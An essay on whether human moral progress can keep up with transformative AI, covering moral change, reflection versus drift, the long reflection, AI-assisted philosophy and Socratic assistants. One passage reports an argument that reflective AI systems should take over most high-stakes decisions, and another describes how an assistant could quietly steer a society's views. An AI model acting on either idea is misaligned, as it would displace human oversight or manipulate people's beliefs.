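# Whether human moral progress can keep pace with transformative AI, and whether values drift toward greater reflection

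## What the two questions ask

Moral progress is change for the better in what people believe or do on moral matters. Philosophers have long argued over whether it happens at all. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, however it works and whether or not it resembles a human mind. Farming spread over thousands of years and industry over several generations, which gave people time to revise their laws and moral views. AI might bring about a change of the same size within years. The first question is whether people's moral views and practices can improve quickly enough to guide that change.

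The other question is how values change, regardless of speed. In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher notes that human values seem to vary across time and place, and asks whether our descendants will have values very different from ours. If they do, those values might merely be different, or they might be the product of reflection, which means testing one's values against arguments, facts, experience and one's other values, and revising them accordingly. Value drift is any change in what people ultimately care about, whatever causes it and whether or not they would endorse it.

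An answer to one question does not settle the other. Imagine a country that spends sixty years studying whether some AI systems can suffer. It holds hearings, funds research, and ends up much wiser, but its companies have been running billions of such systems for fifty-nine of those years. Its neighbour reverses its view in eighteen months because of a popular film, and would have reached the opposite view if the film had ended differently. The neighbour may have reached the right answer in time, but nobody should count on it to do so again.

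### Belief, practice and moral capacity

Moral change is any lasting change, good or bad, in what a society believes or does on moral matters. Moral progress is moral change for the better, in belief, practice or both. Musschenga and Meynen (2017) add in *Moral Progress* that the better state has to develop from the earlier one. For example, an architect who changes a plan at random and happens to get a better house has made no progress in designing it.

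The contrast between belief and practice comes from the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams. In *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999), she describes progress in belief as a deeper understanding of moral concepts people already have, and progress in practice as applying that understanding in behaviour or institutions. A citizen of 1780 who believed that everyone has a right to liberty, and then came to see that "everyone" included the enslaved, had made progress in belief. But nothing improved for the people on the plantations until legislatures and courts acted.

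Belief and practice can also move in opposite directions. The animal rights movement continues to gain momentum, according to *Moral progress*, a survey of the philosophical literature by Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021). Yet Federico Bina points out that several philosophers count the treatment of animals among the clearest cases of moral regress, because more animals now suffer at human hands.

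Moody-Adams holds that moral insight usually comes first and institutions follow, though she allows for the reverse. The philosopher Julia Hermann doubts that this is the usual order. In *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*, a post on the blog Justice Everywhere, she argues that people work out what justice means partly by drafting laws, trying out policies and running into new forms of injustice, so beliefs and practices keep changing each other. Hermann (2019), in *The dynamics of moral progress*, goes further and argues that changes in social, economic and epistemic conditions are the main cause of moral progress. If she is right, people can settle only so much in advance. They would learn some of what they need to know about justice in a world with transformative AI only by living in it, and faster argument would not fully make up for that.

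Bina draws a different contrast, between morally desirable change and progress in morality itself. The fall in European homicide is a test case. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, put it at roughly fiftyfold over five and a half centuries. Some historians and psychologists have argued that the main causes were states that punished killers and markets that rewarded people for dealing peacefully with strangers. If they are right, killings could have fallen without anyone's conscience improving. The Roman emperor Caracalla's edict of 212, which extended citizenship to the free men of the empire, may be a similar case, since some historians surmise that he wanted taxes and soldiers. Buchanan and Powell call such changes moral progress, but reserve the phrase "in the robust sense" for changes that exercise or improve people's moral capacities: their moral reasoning, their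 motives and their ability to use moral concepts. They think the fall in homicide may partly qualify, since many people now refrain from killing because they think it wrong and not only because they fear punishment.

The distinction matters a good deal for the question of pace, though Bina reports that Hanno Sauer does not find it useful. Suppose that meat grown from cells becomes so cheap that the slaughterhouses close, but nobody has changed their mind about pigs. The pigs are as well off as if everybody had. But the society has learnt nothing that it could apply to the next kind of being whose interests come into question, and people need to be good at answering moral questions if a technology keeps raising new ones. However, Buchanan and Powell observe that improvements that do not come from conscience can create the conditions in which consciences later improve. A richer and safer society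 may find it easier to be fair.

### Who is judging

Any claim of progress needs a standard, and the standard belongs to whoever makes the claim. Most Dutch people today would say that the Netherlands has improved morally since the sixteenth century, but the Dutch of the sixteenth century probably would not agree. Members of industrial liberal democracies typically see their societies as the result of progress, "at least from within", as Albersmeier (2022) remarks in *The Concept of Moral Progress*. They would probably see them that way even if values had wandered over the centuries with no direction. Each generation would still find that its ancestors disagreed with it more the further back it looked, and would read this as a slow approach to the truth. The impression of progress is therefore poor evidence that progress has occurred.

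This is the circularity problem, and philosophers have tried two ways of dealing with it. One is to begin with cases that hardly anyone disputes, such as the abolition of slavery, and build a theory around them. Critics cited by Sauer and colleagues object that this takes the present order and many Eurocentric assumptions for granted. Bina also objects, arguing that we can't infer that something is good from the fact that most people think it is. He prefers the second way, which is to state a standard openly and defend it. His own standard is agency, roughly people's ability to weigh alternatives and revise their values for themselves. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell, whom he mainly criticises, fairly reply that any general ethical theory is far more controversial than the judgement that slavery was wrong, so it is odd to use such a theory to support that judgement.

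Stating a standard lets an outsider see exactly what is being claimed and check it, but the reasoning is still circular, because choosing agency over, say, welfare is another value judgement. The easiest standard to apply is the size of the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people think count. Musschenga and Meynen class it as a formal criterion, because one can observe that a circle has widened without first settling the rest of ethics. Counting this as progress still requires a prior belief that wider is better. If a society came to think its statues had interests, its circle would be larger, but few people would call that progress.

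The question about reflection offers a partial way round, because it concerns how people came by their values and not where they ended up. A sixteenth-century preacher and a modern atheist could agree that some change of view had come from weighing arguments while disagreeing about whether it was a good one. (The preacher might add that weighing arguments is the wrong way to come by one's values, and then the circle closes again.)

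How serious this is depends on what one thinks morality is. Moral realists hold that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, while moral anti-realists hold that there are none. For a realist, the judge may be mistaken, but there is at least a truth to be mistaken about. Anti-realists can still speak of progress. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, whose position Musschenga and Meynen describe, holds that people can tell progressive changes from regressive ones without any concept of ethical truth. Realists who think that careful reflection tends to find the moral truth have a reason to expect long-run convergence, in which different people or societies arrive at the same values from different starting points. Anti-realists would need some other reason to expect it, such as a shared human nature.

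### Three ways to change one's mind about meat

People use the phrase "change of values" to mean quite different things. Suppose a woman named Marta eats meat every day and sees nothing wrong with it.

Suppose a woman cares about animals and thinks that none should suffer for a meal, but believes that farmed pigs live outdoors and die without noticing. Then she visits a farm, finds pigs in crates, and stops buying pork. She ultimately cares about the same things as before, and has only lost a false belief about what they required of her. This is not value drift, although it looks like a moral conversion from outside. Many apparent clashes of values may also rest on false beliefs, and better information would settle those that do. It would not settle everything. Philosophical Multicore's *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026) examines which moral uncertainties new facts could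 resolve, and holds that some normative claims can't be settled this way.

Now suppose that Marta knows all about the crates and holds that only human suffering counts. She also thinks it monstrous to beat a dog. A friend asks her how the two views fit together. She could say that beating dogs is wrong only because it makes people cruel, or look for a difference between dogs and pigs that would justify caring about only the dogs. She tries both, finds that she believes neither, gives up the principle and stops eating pork. This is reflection, and it has changed what she cares about. She is working towards reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and particular judgements fit together after mutual revision. Either can be grounds for revising the other. Equilibrium guarantees only that a person's own views fit together, so two people who start from different convictions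 may each reach it and still disagree.

In the last version, Marta never visits a farm, and nobody asks her about dogs. She takes a job in a city where her colleagues don't eat meat and the canteen doesn't serve it. After five years she finds meat disgusting and thinks it wrong to eat, and if asked why, she says it is obvious. If the job had been in cattle country, she would still be eating steak. Her values have drifted too, through pressure, fashion and circumstance. But the change did not involve the capacity that Bina puts at the centre of agency, which is to revise one's values in the light of new information and act on them independently of social pressure, habit and bias.

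People mix the three in practice, and the last two can both involve others. *The Long (Self-)Correction* observes that self-correction often starts with other people, and that a person alone in a room is very unlikely to arrive at the final theory of ethics. Marta's friend influenced her just as her colleagues did, but her friend gave her a reason, and her new view would depend on whether that reason held up. A value's origin also doesn't settle its worth. Marta might pick up her view of meat from the canteen at thirty, examine it at forty, and find that she agrees with it.

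All three Martas would give a pollster the same answer, so a survey that finds growing opposition to meat doesn't show which of the three changes occurred. A society's average view can also shift without anyone changing their mind, through cohort replacement, as older generations die and younger ones with different views take their place.

### What keeping pace could mean

Keeping pace means settling a moral question in time. People who disagree about whether humanity can do this often have different deadlines in mind, three of which are worth separating.

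The strictest test, which might be called the readiness test, is whether people settle a moral question before the technology raises it. For AI systems that might suffer, people would have to agree on what evidence counts and what they would owe such a system before anyone builds one. If Hermann is right that insight depends partly on practice, no society could pass this test completely.

The harm test is looser because it allows people to start arguing once the systems exist, as long as they finish before anyone is harmed. It also requires a change in practice, because beliefs don't prevent harm unless they affect the law or how companies behave.

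To pass the reversibility test, people have to settle the question before decisions become irreversible. The danger is lock-in, a state in which some values or institutions become so entrenched that later generations cannot realistically change them. The locked-in values might be good, but any flaws in them would remain. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that AI systems whose values shift through reflection should take over most high-stakes decisions, partly because this would be much better than locking in present values. *The Long (Self-)Correction* describes a grim case of lock-in, in which someone sends out self-copying spacecraft to fill the universe with matter arranged for maximum pleasure. This turns out to be not at all what they wanted, but by then they are gone. A society can pass the reversibility test by thinking faster or by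 postponing the decision. The long reflection is a proposal to postpone it through a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out its values before taking irreversible steps.

Slavery failed the readiness test and the harm test by thousands of years. It passed the reversibility test because later generations were able to outlaw it, though too late for the people who had lived and died enslaved. If animals count morally, industrial animal farming has failed the same two tests, and whether it will pass the reversibility test is still undecided. The reversibility deadline can also come before the harm deadline. For example, a treaty dividing up other star systems might become irreversible within a decade of its signing but harm nobody for centuries. The end of slavery is reassuring only if people will again have as long as they need to change their minds, which lock-in would prevent.

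## The view that moral progress will fall behind

On the pessimistic view, AI will require people to answer moral questions sooner, but they will go on answering them at about the speed they always have. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the most detailed case for this view. William MacAskill is a moral philosopher, and he and Fin Moorhouse both work at Forethought, an organisation that studies how society might handle advanced AI. They think AI will more likely than not produce a century's worth of technological progress within ten years, and they expect human decision-making to struggle to keep up.

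### A century in a decade

The pace of technological progress depends roughly on research effort, and the total effort of human researchers grows by only about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold each year, and that a system of a given ability costs about a tenth as much to run as it did the year before. Together, these trends mean that the number of AI systems that could be at work grows about 25-fold a year. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI systems contribute little to research. But once they contribute as much as all human researchers combined, total effort will start to grow at close to their rate.

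Doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the number of discoveries, because the easy discoveries go first and people working in parallel get in each other's way. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century of research progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, nearly doubling every year. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to be safe, because laboratory experiments and drug trials would hold some fields back. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches the human effort, or roughly ten million-fold over ten years, which is a thousand times the higher requirement.

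The margin is large enough that the estimates can be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. The argument's weaker step is its earlier assumption that AI systems will become able to do almost all the thinking that research requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this likely within two decades, but multiplying AI research effort won't help if AI systems remain unable to do some essential part of the work.

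To show what such a decade would be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that he believed the participants would have taken a quite different and much riskier course if they had needed to decide within 24 hours.

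Speeding up technology causes trouble if people still think, sleep and argue at their usual rate. If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with another version of the story, in which technology develops exactly as it did over the last century but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Governments may be slower still. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, MacAskill said he expects companies to hand work over to AI much sooner than governments, which worry more about data privacy and procurement. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, wondered whether Congress could sit around the clock in shifts. MacAskill doubted this would come close to meeting the need, and Wiblin added that Congress would probably take too long to agree to it.

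Several of the decisions people would face in such a decade are moral and hard to reverse. Companies could build vast numbers of AI systems before anyone knows whether they are sentient, and could train them to deny that they are. Countries could claim resources in space, and because a star system is probably easier to defend than to attack, the first claims might last indefinitely. Governments could also sign treaties that AI systems would keep enforcing even if both sides came to regret them. Later generations might be unable to abolish such a treaty the way earlier ones abolished slavery.

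One reply is that AI can answer the questions it raises, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for many problems. For example, there is little point in searching by hand for drugs that a much better system will find in an afternoon. But some problems will arrive before the systems that could solve them, and some solutions work only if people agree on them beforehand. For instance, two rival countries that don't know which of them will build superintelligence first might each prefer a guaranteed share of the benefits to a gamble on getting everything. Once one country has built it, that country no longer has this reason to share.

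The worry predates current AI systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) asks readers to imagine that technology had advanced so fast in the Middle Ages that people then were about to build a general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but they would have missed centuries of further thought about politics, philosophy and how to treat one another. Growth can make people wiser, since it brings trade, stability and time to think. The question is how wise a fast-growing society will be when it reaches a given level of technology, compared with one that got there slowly.

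The essay argues that the slower society would usually do better, because societies have improved in these respects over history with almost no reversals. Anyone who doubts that trend has less reason to favor waiting. The essay also acknowledges that conditions are fairly good now and might get worse during the wait, for instance through another cold war.

### How fast AI is moving now

When MacAskill and Moorhouse published their paper in March 2025, the length of the machine-learning tasks that leading AI systems could complete was doubling about every seven months. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, counting tasks that a system completes half the time. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months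 using METR's stricter measure, which counts tasks that a system completes 80% of the time. The trend has become harder to follow because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, and the best systems reached about that length in the spring of 2026.

AI can apparently take over a good deal of the work of AI research without making progress even twice as fast. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It also found no sustained twofold acceleration in research.

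Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives some reasons why it might stay that way for a while. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can invent practice problems, check their answers and train on the correct ones. This is much harder in fields where answers are hard to check, and AI will probably need new methods to learn as much from a few examples as people do. But the same article quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who thinks the takeoff towards fully automated AI research is already under way.

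The two camps disagree about whether AI could transform the world within a year of automating its own research or would need considerably longer. This disagreement matters less for moral deliberation if people need a generation to change their values, because even five years would be too short.

### Learning and becoming

*How long is the long reflection?* (Torges, 2026) traces how the proposed length of the long reflection has shrunk. In a 2018 interview, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another that year he suggested that it might take a million years. By 2026, an essay on viatopia, a society well placed to reach a very good future, suggested that reflection with the help of superintelligence might not take very long. Torges's impression is that people in the field now seriously consider a reflection lasting weeks or months.

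The estimates seem to have fallen because people came to assume that AI would do much of the reflection. Torges thinks this assumption conflates two kinds of reflection, which he calls learning and becoming. Learning means forming more accurate beliefs about anything on which there is a fact of the matter. AI could speed this up enormously by producing evidence and arguments in parallel. People could then defer to the results immediately or take longer to try to understand them.

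Becoming means changing what one values and how one decides. Torges argues that at least some of this involves choosing, and that no procedure for choosing is privileged. Suppose that an AI system scans a man's brain, runs many simulations of him, and reports that he would give up his desire for revenge if he reflected for long enough. He still wants revenge, because the simulated man lost the desire by going through something he hasn't, and hearing about the result doesn't have the same effect. If different ways of simulating his reflection gave different results, he would also have to decide which to trust.

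Torges considers two ways around this. First, the system might predict what the man will choose. But he will hear the prediction before he chooses, so it can be accurate only if it stays true once he has heard it. Either he would have made that choice anyway, or hearing the prediction leads him to make it, in which case the system has decided for him. Second, he might let an AI system decide. He would then have to choose between a system that serves his present values and one that serves the values he would have after reflection, which is the question he started with.

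If moral realism is true, AI might help people find moral truths sooner, but people would still have to care about them. A truth that seemed abhorrent at first might leave them unmoved. Torges concludes that an AI system can act at most as a mentor, coach, friend or artist in the process of becoming, and that this process runs on the timescale of a human life.

This argument gives good reason to think that nobody can skip the process, but much less reason to think that it must take decades. Marta gave up her principle about human suffering after a friend asked her about dogs, and the thinking might have taken her a weekend. Waiting for somebody to ask may take years. Many people never have anyone press them on such a question, and they have jobs that leave them little time for it or friends who would disapprove if they changed their minds. Parliaments, similarly, meet on dates that earlier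 parliaments chose. These delays come from custom, and a shorter working week or a patient AI system to argue with could reduce them.

Some moral progress is inherently slow because it depends on experiences that take years, such as raising a child or growing old. Time also tests whether a change in values lasts. A woman who comes home from a ten-day retreat having lost all her ambition can't yet know whether she has a new value or is in an unusual mood, and she will find out only by living with the change for a while. This delay becomes more useful if AI systems get better at persuading people, because it gives people a chance to notice that they have been talked into something.

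Cohort replacement, one of the ways a society's views change, is slower than either because it depends on people dying. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI-driven medicine might greatly extend healthy lives. If it does, cohort replacement could become even slower while technology speeds up.

AI assistance might also make people less able to sustain the effort of working out what to value. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks that included arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of help from an AI system, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The experiments measured skills, so they don't show that people also give up sooner on moral questions. But working out what to value means staying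 with a hard question for some time, and today's assistants usually answer at once. Liu and colleagues suspect that this reduces persistence. If so, an assistant that asked questions and held back its own view might do less damage.

In principle, people might one day exist as computer simulations and live through a century of experience in a month. They would then have gone through the whole process themselves, but their conclusions would still be only advice to everyone who remained biological.

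Weeks or months therefore look too short for the kind of change Torges has in mind, and ten thousand years looks far longer than his argument requires. Individuals might manage much of this change within years if they had the time and somebody to argue with, though a whole society would probably need longer.

### Whether philosophy can keep up

Torges accepts that AI would speed up learning, but Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety and the nature of philosophy, worries that philosophy might be an exception. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he and Moorhouse discuss whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their ability in programming, mathematics and science.

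The history of philosophy gives one reason to expect moral progress to lag behind technology. Philosophers once studied nature directly, then helped to develop logic, mathematical proof and the scientific method, which scientists and mathematicians could use without settling further philosophical questions. *Philosophy as meta problem solving* claims that these inventions sped up science and technology permanently but gave philosophy only a temporary boost. Philosophers have found no comparable method for philosophy itself. A mathematician can check an AI system's proof line by line, and developers can train the next system on proofs that pass. Nobody has a verified answer to check against when the question is whether it is wrong to copy a digital mind and then delete the copy. Companies also have less to gain from answering that question than from designing a better battery.

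Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, considers several ways humanity might deal with the difficulty of philosophy and doubts that any would go smoothly, because people are easy to mislead, competitors put pressure on one another, and coordination is difficult. Dai concludes that AI developers have to hit an even smaller target than they would if philosophy were easy. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that good research on aligning AI with human values seems to require a correct understanding of what values are, but philosophers have not agreed on one. Its author has become less hopeful that anyone will build systems that are both aligned with people and very good at philosophy.

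Clay and Ontiveros are more optimistic. They argue that AI could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did, and that philosophical progress will probably increase significantly. Dai could accept this and still be worried, because his argument depends on whether philosophy speeds up as much as engineering does.

A better reply is that moral progress often doesn't require settling philosophical questions first. Legislators abolished slavery without agreeing on what values are. But they were dealing with human beings, about whom people already had strong and mostly useful intuitions. If a digital mind splits into several copies that go on to lead different lives, and somebody deletes one of them, it isn't clear whether anyone has died. Intuition helps much less in such cases, so the lack of a good theory could do real harm.

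### Minds that evolved for small groups

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think the problem lies in human nature as well as a lack of time. People evolved in small groups and are reasonably good at being generous to those around them, sharing fairly and punishing cheats, but they are bad at cooperating in huge groups across borders. Their failure to agree on an enforceable way to cut greenhouse gas emissions suggests as much. Technology also keeps increasing the harm that a single person can do. Persson and Savulescu conclude that humanity has a duty to pursue moral enhancement, which means using biomedical technology to strengthen traits such as altruism and empathy.

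Buchanan and Powell agree that people's present morality may be inadequate for modern problems, but they doubt that biomedical enhancement would be a very effective or plausible remedy. A trait's evolutionary origin doesn't show how easily culture can change it now. Where there is little violence, scarcity or disease, people can learn to care about those outside their own group, as the movements to abolish slavery showed. So moral education, and institutions that keep people safe and cooperating, might achieve what Persson and Savulescu hope to achieve through biology. Buchanan and Powell don't rule out enhancement, but they consider the traditional means much more promising.

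A defender of enhancement can accept that human morality is flexible and still doubt that it is flexible enough. In the United States, slavery ended only after a civil war. Refusing to enslave strangers also demands less of people than the worldwide cooperation that dangerous technologies seem to require. Buchanan and Powell put some hope in the spread of liberal democracy, but a single hostile state with a powerful enough weapon could cause a catastrophe no matter how peaceful the others had become. But enhancement faces much the same problem, because a hostile state could refuse to use it.

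For the question of pace, I would not expect enhancement to make much difference either way. 

Any treatment would have to go through human trials, which are among the steps AI can speed up least. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technologies for shaping people's preferences to arrive late in the period of rapid change, after many of the important decisions. They also count these technologies among the possible causes of lock-in, since a religious believer could use one to make it much harder to lose his faith, and then do the same to his children. A person offered such a treatment would still have to use her existing values to decide whether to take it.

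### What an extra year or two could buy

If people can't think much faster, they can try to slow the technology down. MacAskill recommended this in his interview with 80,000 Hours and suggested that the economy should grow by about 10% a year. He and Moorhouse describe several ways to do it. A leading country could get far enough ahead to proceed more cautiously, or governments could require safety tests before release. Developers could also start the rapid growth earlier, while they have less computing power, so that it spreads over a longer period. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for an extra year or two in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026.

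Two extra years, spread evenly, would stretch a century's worth of change from ten years to twelve. Each year would then bring a little over eight years' worth of change instead of ten, which is not much relief. The extra time would help more if it came just before a decision that people could not reverse.

Two years is too short for a new generation to grow up, and probably too short for most people to change what they care about. It is long enough to train officials, fund research on which AI systems might be sentient, and hold public debates about what people would owe them. Governments could also use it to gain more time. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system, and minimum standards for digital minds, such as the ability to express their interests and refuse some tasks. An agreement on probes would leave the question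 of who should own the stars to people who had thought about it for longer. Treaties can take years to negotiate, though, so governments would need to start before the slowdown began.

It also matters who slows down. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay warns that if everyone except the people pursuing fast breakthroughs stopped to think, the result could be worse than if nobody had stopped, because the more thoughtful would be less likely to win the race. Amodei's proposal includes coordination within the industry and between countries. The only part Anthropic committed to unilaterally was letting outside evaluators work inside the company, which would not by itself give anyone more time.

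## The view that AI will speed up moral progress

Optimists agree that AI will raise hard moral questions faster than people are used to, but they expect it to help answer them too. The best-known argument for this comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. To the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit, he argues, a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking. The argument has three premises:

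1. People will at some point build a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence would be better than humans at practically any cognitive pursuit.
3. Ethics is a cognitive pursuit, meaning that its questions have answers one can reach by reasoning and weighing evidence.

The premise about ethics carries the weight. The claim about cognitive pursuits is true almost by definition, since Bostrom counts general wisdom among the things a superintelligence is better at. (This makes the first premise more demanding than it looks. A system that was brilliant at engineering and clumsy at ethics wouldn't count as a superintelligence, but it could still transform the world.)

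Ethics is clearly in part a cognitive pursuit. A superintelligence could tell a hospital how many lives each way of allocating its donated kidneys would save, and point out where the hospital's rules contradict one another. That might not settle whether a patient of twenty should come before a patient of seventy. Moral realists can hope that more reasoning would settle it. For an anti-realist, the answer may depend on what people care about, and a more intelligent mind has no special authority on that.

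Bostrom doesn't claim that a superintelligence would act on its moral insight. Its designers would choose its original motivations, and they could make producing paperclips its only goal. It might then keep making paperclips even if it understood why they don't matter.

People disagree about whether moral ability comes with general ability. A participant in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* once believed that a system superhuman in every cognitive domain would also be superhuman at morality. AlphaZero, which plays board games better than any human, later seemed to be strong evidence that a system can have strategic ability without moral ability. The participant now thinks that recent language models have grasped what it means to be good and don't merely mirror human values, which fits the earlier belief much better. But developers train these models on an enormous amount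 of human moral writing and then train them further to behave well, so the models would probably talk sensibly about ethics even if intelligence didn't bring moral insight.

### Having AI do the philosophy

The most direct use of such an ability would be to have AI systems do moral philosophy. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes research towards this, called "value clarification". The paper also lists value lock-in among the hazards of AI. Lock-in would be less dangerous if AI systems found the mistakes in present values before it happened.

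AI systems will need some philosophical skill in any case. Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that philosophy is central to how people extend their concepts to new situations, and that AI systems will have to do a lot of this. For example, a system instructed to respect patients' wishes has to decide what that instruction requires when a patient wrote one thing before developing dementia and says another now.

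Philosophy might also speed up more than most subjects. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about ethics as Bentham's Bulldog, points out in *Can AI do philosophy?* that philosophy requires few physical experiments, so laboratory work wouldn't slow it down. This applies more to puzzles about rational choice than to questions of justice, if Hermann is right that people work out what justice means partly by trying out laws.

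The main obstacle, the verification problem, is that nobody can check a moral answer the way a mathematician checks a proof. A moral argument can be valid at every step and still start from a premise that nobody should accept. Adelstein takes the problem seriously and sees perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

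Adelstein's case for optimism begins with what humans already know. People are confident that the universe is billions of years old, rather than five minutes old and full of people with false memories, though no experiment could rule out the second possibility. Evolution selected for reproduction, not for getting such questions right, and a general ability to reason was a by-product. Developers could aim at philosophical ability directly, so Adelstein expects them to do better than evolution did. But they can aim only at what they can recognise, so the verification problem arises again.

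He describes two ways round it. The "escalating ladder" relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. Human philosophers would judge AI systems on the quality of their reasoning until some of the systems were better than the judges. Those systems would then judge the next generation, and so on. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought, doubted that this repeated self-evaluation works well enough. Even a small error rate could add up. If each generation had a 95% chance of judging the next one correctly, the chance of ten generations without a mistake would be about 60%. Later generations might correct earlier mistakes, but they might also inherit a tendency to favour arguments that merely sound good.

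The other plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, with some giving more weight to intuitions, for instance, and others to simple theories. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and then put moral questions to the ones that did best. This would weed out bad habits of reasoning but, as Adelstein admits, not bad moral starting points. A system convinced that only suffering matters could forecast elections as well as one convinced that freedom matters too, so the tests wouldn't favor either.

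Adelstein suggests combining the methods and trusting the systems where they agree. This is reasonable if the systems are independent, but systems trained on much the same human writing may share its blind spots. For example, several systems trained on the books of 1700 might all have agreed that some people are natural servants.

Even if an AI found the right answers in ethics, people would still have to be persuaded of them. In his earlier essay, Bentham's Bulldog uses philosophers' distinction between caring about the good *de dicto*, meaning whatever turns out to be good, and caring about it *de re*, meaning particular good things. An environmentalist may love forests and have no wish to switch to a better cause. If an AI told her that forests matter less than she thinks, she might believe it and carry on as before. He thinks most people are like this, and notes that people who conclude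 that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. So if an AI solved ethics, only people who trusted it would change their beliefs, and fewer still would change how they act.

### Helping people think for themselves

People are more likely to act on a conclusion they reached themselves. In 2020, the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an AI system that would help people reach their own conclusions through Socratic questioning. The system would ask a person for her reasons, point out contradictions and missing facts, and leave the decision to her.

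Marta's friend did the same thing by asking about dogs. A Socratic assistant could ask a billion people that kind of question in the same week, which is perhaps the most plausible way for AI to speed up moral change.

The proposal also avoids much of the verification problem, because the assistant can find an inconsistency between two things Marta has said without having to establish whether eating pork is wrong. Marta can then check the inconsistency for herself.

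But the assistant still has to choose which questions to ask. Asking Marta about dogs pushes her towards caring about pigs, while asking whether she would also refuse to swat a mosquito may push her back. Both questions are fair, and neither tells her what to think. If one company's assistant asked everybody the same question first, it could move a whole society's views in one direction while each person felt they had reached their view alone.

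Other tools would give advice on the spot. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes five of them under the heading "angels-on-the-shoulder". They are meant to narrow the gap between how well people could make decisions and how well they do. One is a recommender system that selects what people read and watch based on their considered values and what they will endorse in the long run, instead of what holds their attention now. Another would help people learn about a topic or keep up with it. These tools mostly help with progress in practice. For example, a man who already believes he should be patient with his elderly father might welcome a warning before he sends an angry message, though he doesn't need a better theory of filial duty.

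Later endorsement is a sensible test of such tools because it identifies videos that people stay up late watching and regret the next day. But it misses a tool that changes what people endorse, as the canteen did with Marta. A developer could test for this by showing people how the tool had influenced them and asking whether they still approved.

AI advice also carries the risk of moral deskilling, in which people get worse at moral judgement because they seldom exercise it. Someone who consults an assistant before every apology may apologise better than before but become unable to do it alone. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term enfeeblement for the general problem of know-how eroding as people delegate more and more to machines. Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* gives the example of drivers who follow Google Maps down obviously dangerous routes. The American Enterprise Institute's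 Council on AI Ethics, a group of nineteen public thinkers, writes in The New Atlantis' *Offloading Ourselves* (2026) that it wants people to have a better idea of who they are and who they hope to become before they ask what to do about AI. Moral advice matters here because people form their character partly by deciding how to treat others.

The experiments by Liu and colleagues make moral deskilling plausible without testing it directly. How much deskilling matters depends on what people still need the skill for. Drivers who rely on satellite navigation can mostly manage without a sense of direction until the signal fails, but people who rely on moral advice constantly need their own judgement to tell whether the adviser is any good. The verification problem would therefore get worse as people came to rely on advice. A Socratic assistant is safer in this respect because people practise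 moral judgement by answering its questions.

### A society that can steer

All of these tools help only if people have the time and freedom to use them. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill asks what kind of society would give people both. His answer is viatopia, a society on track for a near-best future even though it hasn't yet chosen one. He compares it to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know to move to higher ground where they can see.

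MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians decide what the ideal society is and pursue it, and their descendants have usually been appalled by the result. "Protopians" solve the most urgent problem, then the next. MacAskill has more sympathy for them, but he thinks their method will fail when many huge problems arrive together. It gives people no way to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom. Someone aiming for viatopia would ask which choice leaves society better able to steer its future.

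To describe what would help a society steer, MacAskill borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which rational people want whatever their other aims, such as health and freedom of thought. For a society, the equivalents might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. MacAskill also lists conditions for good reflection, such as keeping many futures possible and arranging public debate so that better arguments win over time.

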